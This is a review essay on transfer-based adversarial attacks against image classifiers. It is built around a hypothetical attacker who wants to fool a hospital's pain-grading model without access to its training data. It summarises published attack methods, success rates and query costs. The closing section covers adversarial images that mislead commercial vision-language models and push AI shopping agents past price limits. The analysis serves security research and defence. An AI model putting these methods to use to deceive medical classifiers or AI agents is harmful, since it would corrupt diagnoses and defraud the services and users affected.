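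Serrano and colleagues found that projected gradient descent with ε at 9/255 transferred between detectors 89.8% of the time within one dataset and 66.7% of the time in what they call the cross-dataset case. They take this to mean that attackers don't need the defender's data. But the surrogates and targets were all trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from another dataset. When they attacked each detector using its own parameters, success also fell, from 99.6% within one dataset to 65.1% in the cross-dataset case. An attacker with those parameters has full access to the detector, so missing training data can't explain the fall.

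The results on hardening are more useful. The most varied adversarial training reduced the average success rate of transferred attacks from 68.7% to 6.2% on pictures from the detectors' own collection. On pictures from elsewhere, the rate was 55.8% before hardening and 57.0% after. Photographs that patients take at home may differ from the hospital's training photographs in the same way, in which case hardening the classifier might not help much.

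### Medical images and a shared starting point

If shared pretraining makes two models alike, an attacker might not need the target's training data. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, using 88,702 photographs of the back of the eye, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue.

They set aside test images and randomly split the rest of each dataset into two halves that shared no patients. They trained the target on the first half, and the surrogates on the first half, the second half, or a random 50% of the second half. "Different data" here therefore means images of other patients from the same source, which match the target's training data much more closely than images from another hospital would.

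The changes to the pictures were small, about 2.5 grey levels out of 255. When the researchers randomly shuffled these changes across the picture, the targets did about as well as on clean pictures, so the damage came from the attack and not from noise.

The results are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random picture with the disease above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and lower values are worse than that. The table covers surrogates with the target's architecture and no pretraining.

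| Attacker's training pictures | Eyes | Chest X-rays | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| The target's own | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| The same number of new ones | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Half as many new ones | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

On tissue images, more than half of the attack's effect depended on having the target's own images, and halving the number of new images made no real difference. On eye images, the number of images mattered more. Replacing the target's images with the same number of new ones raised the AUC by 0.12, and halving the number of new ones raised it by another 0.19. This is close to the experiment missing from the previous section, but it doesn't include an attacker who has a small part of the target's data.

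When the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's, the choice of training images mattered less. The target's AUC under attack was 0.64 when the surrogate had learned from the target's own X-rays and 0.65 when it had learned from new ones. For tissue images, the figures were 0.71 and 0.74. The target's own images still gave a clear advantage only for eye images, where they lowered the AUC to 0.55, compared with 0.66 for new images.

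Pretraining could have a larger effect than any of this. When both models started from ImageNet networks and were then trained on the same eye photographs, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, so the target ranked practically every diseased eye below every healthy one. Even with different architectures, the AUC fell to 0.24. When the attacker trained the surrogate from scratch, the pretrained target's AUC fell only to 0.80.

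The effect was weaker for chest X-rays and reversed for tissue images, where attacks transferred less well between pretrained models. Bortsova and colleagues point out that pretraining had improved accuracy most for eye images and not at all for tissue images. They suggest that a network keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet when it is useful, which makes two such networks more alike.

They then trained the target on only a tenth of the first half of each collection, which was about 3,900 photographs for the eye collection. They trained the surrogate on ten times as many images, all from other patients.

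| Pretraining and architecture | Eyes | Chest X-rays | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained, no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Both pretrained, different architecture | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Neither pretrained, no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Neither pretrained, same architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Without pretraining, the attacks had almost no effect, but the eye classifier hardly worked even without an attack. A hospital with a few thousand private photographs would probably have to start from a public pretrained network to get a usable classifier. If pain grading resembles the eye task, keeping those photographs secret might offer little protection against an attacker who starts from the same network and has many similar pictures.

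Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers use fewer standard components where this doesn't hurt accuracy too much, and not publish which ones they use. This approach relies partly on secrecy, which Kerckhoffs's principle warns against, and they recommend it only in addition to other defences.

### Aiming for a chosen wrong answer

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce the wrong answer the attacker chose. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the two kinds of attack are the same. Most of the experiments on different data, including DUMB and the tests on eyes and tissue, use two classes, so they can't show whether different data lowers the success rate of one kind more than the other.

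The difference matters at the hospital. If the hospital grades pain in eleven steps, an untargeted attack may lower a patient's grade when it was meant to raise it. The patient doesn't need a specific grade, though, only a sufficiently high one.

A targeted attack normally pushes a picture towards the chosen class in the surrogate, which is impossible if the surrogate doesn't have that class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, use a stand-in class instead. They run pictures from each of the surrogate's classes through the target and record the labels it gives. If the target has a class for big cats but none for house cats, and it labels many house cats as big cats, then "house cat" can stand in for "big cat". The attacker pushes a picture towards "house cat" on the surrogate and hopes that the target labels it "big cat".

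For their first tests, they grouped ImageNet categories into broader classes and assigned 15 to the surrogates and 15 others to the targets. In one version, the surrogates and targets had related classes, such as different breeds of dog. In the other, the surrogates had all the dogs and the targets all the cats. All the images came from ImageNet, so these tests changed the labels and the examples but not the source.

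In a harder test, the attacks used surrogates trained on ImageNet against models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes such as campsites and bookshops. Eight of the 20 classes the attacks aimed for were in both datasets. In all the tests, ε was 16/255, and the target models had classified every picture correctly before the attack. The table gives averages over the pairs of chosen class and stand-in that Inkawhich and colleagues report for their strongest attack.

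| Test | Any wrong answer | The chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet groups, related classes | 63.5% | 32.5% |
| ImageNet groups, less related classes | 54.5% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet to Places365, chosen class in both | 88.8% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet to Places365, chosen class only in the target | 83.7% | 26.4% |

Targeted success fell more than the rate of wrong answers in both comparisons. With less related classes, the rate of wrong answers fell by about a seventh and targeted success by about a third. On Places365, choosing a target class that the surrogate lacked cut the rate of wrong answers by 6% and targeted success by 40%. The comparisons are not fully controlled, since each row covers different classes and some may be easier to imitate. All the attacks also aimed for a chosen class, so an attack designed only to cause errors might have caused more.

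Success varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Using "mountain tent" as a stand-in for "campsite" gave 59.5% targeted success, but using "geyser" for "hot spring" gave only 6.6%, even though the target got 83.7% of those pictures wrong. Success also depended on the starting picture. When attacks used "lizard" as a stand-in to make the target answer "snake", 84% succeeded on pictures of monkeys but only 32% on pictures of clothing.

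Inkawhich and colleagues also chose class pairs that looked promising based on the target's outputs. An attacker who needs a particular class may find no good stand-in, and even a strong match didn't guarantee success. With "boat" standing in for "large vehicle", the attack made the target output the chosen class only 2.1% of the time.

The attack method made at least as much difference as the labels. The strongest attack changes the image so that the surrogate's internal layers respond as they would to the stand-in class. A more common momentum attack, which works on the surrogate's final output, caused the Places365 models to err 57.8% of the time on average but produced the chosen answer only 2.6% of the time. It was therefore nearly useless as a targeted attack, although its error rate alone would make it look fairly effective.

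Finding stand-ins takes queries. For Places365, Inkawhich and colleagues ran all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set through one of the target models. The matches hardly depended on the target's architecture, and most were what a person would expect, so the researchers think an attentive attacker could sometimes guess them without querying the model. At the hospital, the attacker would have to guess. Someone with photographs graded "mild", "moderate" and "severe" could reasonably use "severe" as a stand-in for the top few of eleven grades, but wouldn't know whether the hospital's classifier would give those faces the top grades.

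## Attacks designed to work without the target's data

Researchers have published several attacks, most of them between 2016 and 2022, for an attacker who has none of the hospital's photographs. Some query the hospital's classifier for labels. Others make no queries and rely on a few similar pictures, or on pictures and models that anyone can download.

### Labels from the target

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who can send pictures to a classifier and see only the label that comes back. The attacker starts with a small seed set, such as ten pictures of each digit, and builds the surrogate in rounds. In each round, they ask the target to label any new pictures, train the surrogate on the whole set, and then add an altered copy of every picture:

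$$S_{\rho+1} = \left\{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]\right) : x \in S_\rho\right\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $S_\rho$ is the set of pictures in round ρ, and $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label for picture $x$. $J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the rate at which the surrogate's score for that label changes with each pixel. λ is the step size, which was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in most of the tests.

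This step resembles making an adversarial example, except that the copies don't have to fool anything. They lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, and the target's labels for them then correct the surrogate's boundary where it is misplaced. Papernot and colleagues had also tried sending the target random noise, but surrogates couldn't learn from the labels it returned. Since all the labels come from the target, an attacker who could query the hospital's classifier this way wouldn't have to guess its pain scale.

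The set doubles in every round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. An attacker can make fewer queries by copying only a fixed number of pictures in the later rounds. In one example, this cuts the total over ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

To test the attack on a model they couldn't inspect, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier automatically and reported only its accuracy (94.97%). They then trained two surrogates, one starting from 150 digits in MNIST's test set and the other from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. With ε at 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered using the MNIST surrogate and 78.72% of those altered using the hand-drawn one, a difference of only 5.5 points.

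The surrogate whose training began with the trackpad drawings got only 67% of ordinary test digits right, and the other got 81.2%. In a separate test on 43 kinds of traffic sign, the least accurate of three surrogates produced attacks that transferred as well as the others' or better. A surrogate can be wrong fairly often and still be useful to the attacker, as long as its answers change at the same points as the target's.

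They repeated the test on services run by Amazon and Google, again with 100 seed digits from MNIST's test set. The table shows the share of altered digits that each service misclassified. Logistic regression is a simple linear classifier.

| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
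| 2,000, chosen more carefully | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These were easy targets. Papernot and colleagues had trained all three themselves with the companies' automatic tools, and Amazon's turned out to be a logistic regression, which is among the classifiers most vulnerable to this kind of attack. The attack was also allowed to change each pixel by a very large amount, about 76 grey levels out of 255. As they raised this limit (ε) against MetaMind, its classifier increasingly labelled everything as a 4 or an 8, probably because the changes were obscuring the digits. The percentages also include the roughly 5% to 8% of digits that the services would have misread without any attack.

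Adversarial training made a target much harder to fool, provided that the training used large enough changes. When Papernot and colleagues trained a local target on changes of 0.3, the surrogate's attacks at ε = 0.3 fooled it only 1.31% of the time. When they trained it on changes of 0.15, attacks of the same size fooled it 38.54% of the time.

An attack using the second target's own gradients did worse, at 10.12%, than the one using the surrogate's. Hardening had flattened the target's gradients near the training images without moving the decision boundary far enough away, while the unhardened surrogate's gradients still pointed toward that boundary. The best possible attack with white-box access is at least as strong as any attack without it, but a simple one-step attack can do better using a surrogate's gradients.

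### Synthetic pictures

The attacker in *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) has no seed pictures. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, the target labels them, and the surrogate learns to give the same answers. Meanwhile the generator learns to make pictures on which the surrogate and the target disagree, so the queries go where the surrogate still has something to learn. With $d(T,D)$ for the distance between the target's answers and the surrogate's, the two networks minimise

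$$\mathcal{L}_D = d(T,D), \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = e^{-d(T,D)} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_C$$

The surrogate's loss $\mathcal{L}_D$ falls as its answers get closer to the target's, and the first part of the generator's loss $\mathcal{L}_G$ falls as they get further apart. The extra term $\mathcal{L}_C$, with a weight α of 0.2, stops the generator from producing only a few classes. The generator has one branch for each class, so the attacker has to know how many classes there are. $\mathcal{L}_C$ penalizes the generator when a picture from one branch isn't classified as that branch's class. Ideally the target would classify the pictures, but training needs gradients, which the attacker can't get from the target, so the surrogate classifies them instead.

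Zhou and colleagues compared these surrogates with ones trained on the target's actual training set. The table shows how often attacks made using each surrogate fooled the target on pictures the target had classified correctly. The attack was a multi-step method much like projected gradient descent.

| Target | Surrogate trained on the target's data | Synthetic pictures, target returns scores | Synthetic pictures, target returns labels only |
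|---|---|---|---|
| Local network, MNIST | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| Local network, CIFAR-10 | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
| Microsoft Azure tutorial model, MNIST | 66.25% | 96.42% | 98.35% |

On two of the three targets, surrogates trained on synthetic pictures and the target's scores clearly outperformed those trained on the real training data. A likely reason is that a surrogate can learn the task from training data, but it needs the target's answers to learn how that particular model behaves, including its mistakes. The Azure model was only 91.93% accurate on digits, so it had many quirks that a surrogate trained on MNIST alone wouldn't have learned.

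The small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 were harder. Surrogates classified only 25.15% of ordinary pictures correctly when the target returned scores and 20.35% when it returned only labels, compared with 10% for guessing. The surrogate's architecture also changed the result far more than the choice of data did. With scores, attacks built on a VGG-13 surrogate fooled the VGG-16 target 93.13% of the time, compared with 59.71% for a ResNet-50 and 31.70% for a ResNet-18. Zhou and colleagues compared only the ResNet-50 with a surrogate trained on the real data.

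The method needs millions of queries. Against Azure, the version that uses scores levelled off after 2 million queries and the version that uses labels after 20 million. At ten queries a second, 20 million would take 23 days. The attacker avoids collecting the 60,000 labelled digits in the MNIST training set, but 20 million queries require the target to label 333 times as many images.

An attacker who can query a model that freely could also attack it without a surrogate. Zhou and colleagues tested an attack that searches for each adversarial example directly, and it always succeeded, using about 671 queries per picture. The surrogate attack saves queries only for someone who wants to alter more than about 30,000 pictures, although it lets the attacker make each new one without contacting the target. Zhou and colleagues argue that the surrogate attack's queries are harder to track because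 no two are alike. That may be true for a busy commercial service, but a hospital would surely notice 20 million photographs sent to its model.

More recent query-based attacks, such as *Contract And Conquer*, start from real pictures again. Labels from the target added little for Jalwana and colleagues' surrogates, which had already been trained on scraped pictures. This suggests that such labels help most when an attacker has little else.

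### Twenty pictures and no queries

Neither approach works against the hospital, because the attacker there never sees the model's output. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) studied an attacker who cannot query the target and has neither a large dataset nor a model trained on one. This attacker has at most 20 labelled pictures from two classes, including the picture to be altered.

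An ordinary classifier memorises 20 pictures almost at once and learns little that applies to others. Li and colleagues instead used an auto-encoder, a network with an encoder that compresses a picture into a short description and a decoder that rebuilds a picture from it. Because the network has to produce a whole picture rather than one label, it has much more to learn from each example.

A plain auto-encoder only learns to copy its input, and it can do that without noticing what distinguishes a dog from a lorry. In the most successful version, the network has to turn every picture into a standard picture of its class:

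$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i)) - x^{(y_i)}\right\|^2$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ and $x^{(1)}$ are two of the attacker's own pictures, one chosen at random from each class, and $y_i$ is the class of picture $x_i$. If the classes are "pain" and "no pain", the network has to turn every face in pain into one particular face in pain, which requires telling the classes apart. The attack then looks for a small change to the input that moves the output away from the chosen picture for the correct class and towards the one for the other class. A second stage strengthens the effect of that change inside the encoder.

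They tested several surrogates against eight well-known ImageNet classifiers, with ε at 0.1 (about 25 grey levels, 60% more than the usual 16). Lower classifier accuracy means a better attack.

| Surrogate | Average accuracy of the targets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 20 pictures | 81.29% |
| Plain auto-encoder, 20 pictures | 57.78% |
| Auto-encoder that solves jigsaws of the pictures | 46.04% |
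| Auto-encoder that turns rotated pictures upright | 45.35% |
| Auto-encoder with one pair of standard pictures | 33.94% |
| Auto-encoder with 20 pairs and 20 decoders | 31.26% |
| ResNet-50 trained on the targets' 1.2 million pictures | 36.26% |

On average, the auto-encoders trained on 20 pictures did slightly better than the ResNet-50 trained on the targets' entire training set. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Li and colleagues used the ResNet-50 with only the basic attack, and the missing second stage could easily explain the five-point difference. The large gap between the auto-encoders and the ordinary classifier trained on the same 20 pictures is better evidence that the training method matters when data is scarce.

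They also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity recognition system, using ten photographs of two people for each surrogate. Clarifai had recognised every clean face. The table compares these surrogates with Arcface, a face-recognition network trained on millions of pictures.

| ε | Clarifai's accuracy, ten photographs | Clarifai's accuracy, Arcface |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.40% | 14.29% |
| 0.08 | 33.67% | 21.85% |

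An attacker with ten photographs instead of millions scored about one point lower at the larger budget and nearly 12 points lower at the smaller one. The budgets differ by only five grey levels, so the small gap at the larger budget reflects the size of the allowed change as much as the data. With a limit of 8 grey levels, which is common in other tests, the attacker's lack of data might matter much more.

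The face tests are more informative about data access than the ImageNet tests, because ImageNet's validation pictures come from the same source as the targets' training data. The faces came from a different collection than the one used to train the study's two open face-recognition models. Li and colleagues say that none of the faces had been part of any target's training data, but they could hardly have checked this for Clarifai, a commercial system whose training data nobody outside the company knows.

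This attack needs a new surrogate for every picture, with up to 15,000 training steps each time. That is manageable for a patient with a single photograph but tedious for a gang with hundreds of patients. The attack also may not work on pain, because two grades of pain on the same face may differ less obviously than two celebrities or two kinds of object. Even Li and colleagues' best ImageNet surrogates could tell their two classes apart only 73.12% of the time.

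### Generators trained on unrelated pictures

An attacker with no suitable photographs can still download paintings, comics or holiday snaps. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to fool a fixed classifier by altering pictures within the budget. Once trained, the generator can alter any picture in one quick pass.

Their main change was to the loss. The usual loss depends only on the classifier's scores for the altered picture, $a'$. Theirs also uses the scores for the clean picture, $a$:

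$$L = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

The new loss favours a generator that lowers the score of the original class $y$ much more than it lowers the others. The generator therefore learns to cause a large change in the classifier's answer, and this change depends less on the particular training pictures. With paintings as the training pictures and ResNet-152 as the fixed classifier, the new loss raised the fooling rate on four other ImageNet classifiers by 7 to 9 points.

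Naseer and colleagues report success rates as high as 99% for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical pictures. The highest rates come from tests in which the fixed classifier used to train the generator had, like the targets, learned from ImageNet. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled the very similar VGG-19 on 98.97% of pictures and ResNet-152 on 47.90%. With ImageNet pictures instead of paintings, the figures were 99.44% and 52.64%. The pictures the generator was trained on therefore made little difference, but the attacker still benefited from the targets' training data through the classifier.

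In a stricter test, the fixed classifier was ChexNet, which diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures whose label changed under a perturbation budget of 10 grey levels.

| Generator's training pictures | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| Paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
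| Comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

An attacker with only X-rays beat random noise by 17 percentage points on VGG-19 but by about 4 points on the other two networks. Naseer and colleagues end by reporting much higher rates, about 88% on one network and 72% on others, but with a budget of 32 grey levels. Random noise alone changed between 40% and 61% of the labels at that budget.

Even ChexNet had some exposure to the targets' data, because Rajpurkar and colleagues built it in 2017 from a network already trained on ImageNet. That may partly explain the modest success in this table.

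*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who has ImageNet and the public networks trained on it, and wants to fool classifiers for other tasks without querying them. A real attacker is more likely to have this kind of access, since ImageNet is much easier to get than a hospital's X-rays.

A classifier's final layers are specific to its own classes, so Zhang and colleagues targeted a middle layer, where networks tend to respond to more general features such as textures and shapes. They train a generator to alter pictures so that the layer's response differs as much as possible from its response to the clean versions. One refinement randomly varies the brightness and contrast of the training pictures to imitate other datasets. Another averages many of the layer's responses to find the important parts of the picture and concentrates the attack there.

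The table shows the targets' accuracy when the public network was a DenseNet-169, the generator used the second refinement, and the budget was 10 grey levels. For birds, cars and aircraft, the figures are averages over three targets.

| Target's task | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 93.8% | 84.6% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 74.3% | 54.3% | 39.0% |
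| STL-10 (10 kinds of object) | 77.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.0% |
| Bird species | 86.9% | 80.1% | 25.8% |
| Car models | 93.6% | 89.2% | 25.7% |
| Aircraft models | 92.1% | 82.9% | 10.7% |

Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, did little damage to most of these classifiers, so testing it alone would make unrelated data seem nearly useless. The generator did much better on birds, cars and aircraft, but had little effect on house numbers. Other versions of the attack reduced accuracy to 52.8% on CIFAR-10 and 81.5% on house numbers, with the same pattern.

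All of these results count any wrong answer as a success. An attacker who needs a particular answer has to know something about the target class. The generator in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) can be trained on paintings, but it also needs pictures of the chosen class. Its tests used 1,300 pictures per class from ImageNet's training set. They didn't need labels, but someone still had to collect them. At the hospital, an attacker using a similar number would need well over a thousand photographs of faces that the classifier would grade as severe pain.

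### Public pretrained models

The generator may have worked so well on birds, cars and aircraft because developers usually build such classifiers by fine-tuning a public ImageNet network. They do this for birds because collections of bird photographs are small. If Zhang and colleagues' targets were built this way, the attacker shared most of the targets' training, even without any labelled bird photographs.

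Image size is another possible reason. The bird, car and aircraft pictures were 448 pixels on each side and the CIFAR and house-number pictures only 32, so the attacker had nearly 200 times as many pixels to change. Telling two similar birds apart may also depend on fine detail that a faint pattern easily disrupts. A fair test would train each bird classifier twice, once from public weights and once from scratch, and attack both.

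It is easy to see why public weights should help. Suppose the hospital's developer takes a public encoder $f$, which turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, leaves it unchanged, and trains only a final layer on patients' faces. The score for pain grade $k$ is then $s_k(x) = w_k^{\top}f(x) + b_k$, and a change δ to the photograph alters it by

$$w_k^{\top}\left(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\right)$$

The attacker can download $f$ and calculate everything inside the brackets exactly. Only the weights $w_k$ are private. With eleven grades, the final layer has 22,539 parameters. If the encoder is a ResNet-50, the encoder has about 23.5 million, so the attacker holds 99.9% of the model's parameters.

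Without the $w_k$, the attacker can still move the 2,048 numbers far from their original values, much as Zhang and colleagues' generator does, and hope that the grade changes. To raise the grade, the attacker also needs to know roughly which direction corresponds to "more pain". They could estimate this by training their own final layer on graded photographs, which would take far fewer photographs than training a whole network.

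The usual measure of data overlap isn't much help here. If the hospital has 40,000 photographs and the public encoder was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, the attacker's encoder was trained on 97% of the examples used for the hospital's model, but the remaining 3% are the only ones with a pain grade.

Developers often also fine-tune the encoder, which moves it away from the public version. How far it moves probably depends on the task. This may be why shared pretraining helped the attacker so much on Bortsova and colleagues' eye photographs but not at all on their tissue images.

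In Mamede and colleagues' 2026 tests on deepfake detectors, shared pretraining helped the attacker more than shared training data did. But their surrogates were all trained to detect deepfakes, just as Bortsova and colleagues' surrogates were trained to analyze medical images. Neither experiment tested an attacker who used a public encoder without training a model on the target's task.

Unless the developer has named the public encoder it used, such an attacker also has to guess which one it was. Without query access, the attacker can only pick a few popular encoders and look for a change that works on all of them. The guess doesn't have to be exactly right, since the DenseNet-169 attack in the table above also worked on bird classifiers with different architectures. If the target is a company's own model with unpublished weights and data, there may be no suitable encoder to download.

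### What each route demands

| Route | Queries | Pictures | Public weights | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed pictures labelled by the target | 800 to 6,400 in the tests on digits | About 100 | None | A few rounds of training a small surrogate |
| Synthetic pictures labelled by the target | 2 million to 20 million | None | None | A generator and a surrogate trained together on millions of pictures |
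| Auto-encoder | None | 10 to 20, in two classes | None | A new surrogate for each altered picture |
| Generator trained on unrelated pictures | None | 10,000 to 1.2 million, all public | A classifier for some other task | One long training run, then very little per picture |
| Public encoder shared with the target | None | Perhaps none for any wrong answer, and some for a chosen one | The target's starting point, or something close to it | Little more than an ordinary attack |

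None of these attackers needs the target's private training set, but each needs a substitute for it. Using synthetic pictures comes closest to removing the need for data, since the attacker has no real pictures, but the target has to supply millions of labels. The two query routes depend on access to the model instead of its training data. A developer can limit that access by capping queries or, like the hospital, by never returning an answer.

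Attacks that don't query the target are harder to block. The hospital can't stop anyone from photographing ten faces or downloading ImageNet, and its only real control is over which public network it builds on. However, these attackers mostly can't choose which wrong answer the target gives. The auto-encoder pushes a picture towards the attacker's other class, so using "severe pain" as that class might raise a patient's grade, but Li and colleagues measured only whether the target was wrong.

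## Tests and incidents on deployed systems

An outsider who attacks a company's live system usually doesn't know what data the company trained it on. Papernot and colleagues did know in some of the commercial tests in the previous section, because they had uploaded the training data themselves. Tests on systems with undisclosed training data are closer to a real attack, but they can't show how much of the surrogate's data was also used to train the target.

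### Four commercial vision services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They trained their surrogate models on small public datasets. They used ten ImageNet classes with about 500 pictures each for object recognition, and 10,000 pictures from the face dataset Adience for gender classification. Google's service didn't classify gender, so they attacked only the other three on that task.

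The surrogates differed in architecture, depth and pretraining. Some were trained only on the original pictures, and others also on randomly distorted copies or adversarial examples. Pairing the surrogates with nine attack methods gave 180 combinations. Mao and colleagues altered the same 200 pictures per task for each combination, with ε at 0.1 (about 25 grey levels). They call this a stress test because people can sometimes see the noise.

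Even deciding whether a service had made a mistake was difficult. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand the labels they would accept from each service for each class. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two services.

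They counted a picture as misclassified if the service returned no acceptable label, and as matched if the service gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate. A picture can count as matched but not misclassified, since a service can return both the right label and the wrong one.

The table gives the results for objects. The first two numeric columns are averages over all nine attacks and all ResNet surrogates.

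| Service | Misclassified, surrogate attacks | Matched, surrogate attacks | Misclassified, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

On the gender task, error rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and on whether the picture showed a man or a woman.

For the noise column, Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by the full 0.1. They tried up to 1,000 patterns per picture until one fooled a surrogate. This method needed no gradients, but it caused more errors on every service than the average attack did.

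The averages include several attacks that look for the smallest change that will fool the model, and these hardly transferred. But the single-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues also moves every pixel by the full budget. The regression Mao and colleagues fitted to their results implies that this attack caused errors on about 30% of pictures at Google and 14% at Amazon. Both rates are still below those for noise.

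Mao and colleagues conclude that the overall size of the change matters more than the largest change to any one pixel. The noise result also suggests that many of the errors depended little on what the surrogates had learned. If so, better training data wouldn't have helped the attacker much. With a limit of 8 or 16 grey levels per pixel, the surrogate would probably matter more. The percentages include any pictures that a service would have got wrong without an attack.

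### Laboratory findings that did not carry over

Mao and colleagues compared their results with earlier findings from research models.

| Laboratory finding | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | VGG-16 did about 8 points better than both shallower and deeper VGG networks, and the depth of a ResNet made no difference on objects |
| VGG surrogates transfer better than others | No architecture stood out |
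| Attacks transfer better if they give the wrong class a wider lead in the surrogate's raw scores | A wider lead often made no difference |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Services gave the surrogate's wrong answer on 3% to 10% of pictures |
| Single-step attacks transfer better than multi-step ones | The same |

The first row does not straightforwardly contradict Demontis and colleagues, who recommended simple surrogates. They measured complexity by how much a surrogate's loss varies, while Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters. Demontis and colleagues' most complex surrogate was a two-layer network, and a network of that kind classified only about 15% of pictures correctly on the ten-class task here. On the easier gender task, the shallowest ResNet did beat the deepest, by about 2 points.

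Pretraining the surrogates had surprisingly little effect. Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet caused 1.8 points fewer errors on objects than surrogates trained from scratch, but about 2 points more matches. By contrast, in the tests on eye photographs by Bortsova and colleagues, shared pretraining let the attacker ruin the target's performance completely. The results may differ because the eye classifier also started from ImageNet, whereas nobody outside the four companies knows what their models started from.

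The choice of service accounted for 65% of the variation in error rates, and the attack method for 24%. Pretraining and the treatment of the training pictures together accounted for about 1%. Mao and colleagues trained every surrogate for a task on the same public collection, so they didn't measure how much the quality of the attacker's data matters.

They also found that altered pictures transferred better if the surrogate had got the original wrong. A patient with several photographs could use this by choosing the one that the surrogate overgrades unaltered, then altering and uploading it.

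The ranking of the services may not have lasted. Amazon said at the time that its service kept learning from new data, and a company can replace a model without telling anyone. Mao and colleagues advise against using their figures to compare the companies.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. Many contain an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that the language part can use. A common surrogate is CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not its training pictures, so an attacker can use it without having any of that data.

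The attacker starts with two pictures, for example one of a pizza and one of elephants, and changes the pizza picture slightly until the public encoder gives it nearly the same numbers as the elephant picture. If the commercial model's own encoder responds similarly, the model will describe elephants when shown the changed pizza picture.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) includes examples in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, opened in an ordinary web browser, all described an altered image of a pizza in terms of elephants and their surroundings. They also mistook a panda for a dog. These examples show that the attack can work on recent products as customers use them, but not how often it fails, because researchers choose which examples to publish.

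*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports that over 90% of attacks succeeded against three somewhat older models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attack combines several surrogate models and matches small regions of the altered picture to a picture chosen by the attacker, so that the change contains recognisable details. In failed attacks, the change was often a vague, even pattern. The paper measures success by whether keywords for the chosen picture's subject appear in the model's description.

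*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used ALBEF, another public model, as the surrogate. Its attack succeeded 67.71% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 67.46% on GPT-4o, compared with 52.71% and 58.70% without the correction named in the title. An attack counted as successful if the CLIP similarity between the picture and the description was too low. This is a looser standard, because any sufficiently wrong description counts.

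*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which uses altered pictures to get AI agents past price limits, reports much lower success rates. With a single open model as the surrogate, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Using both surrogates together raised the rate to 41%, and adding two more raised it only to 45%. The paper's explanation is that an attack on several CLIP-based models has to exploit what they have in common, which other models may share.

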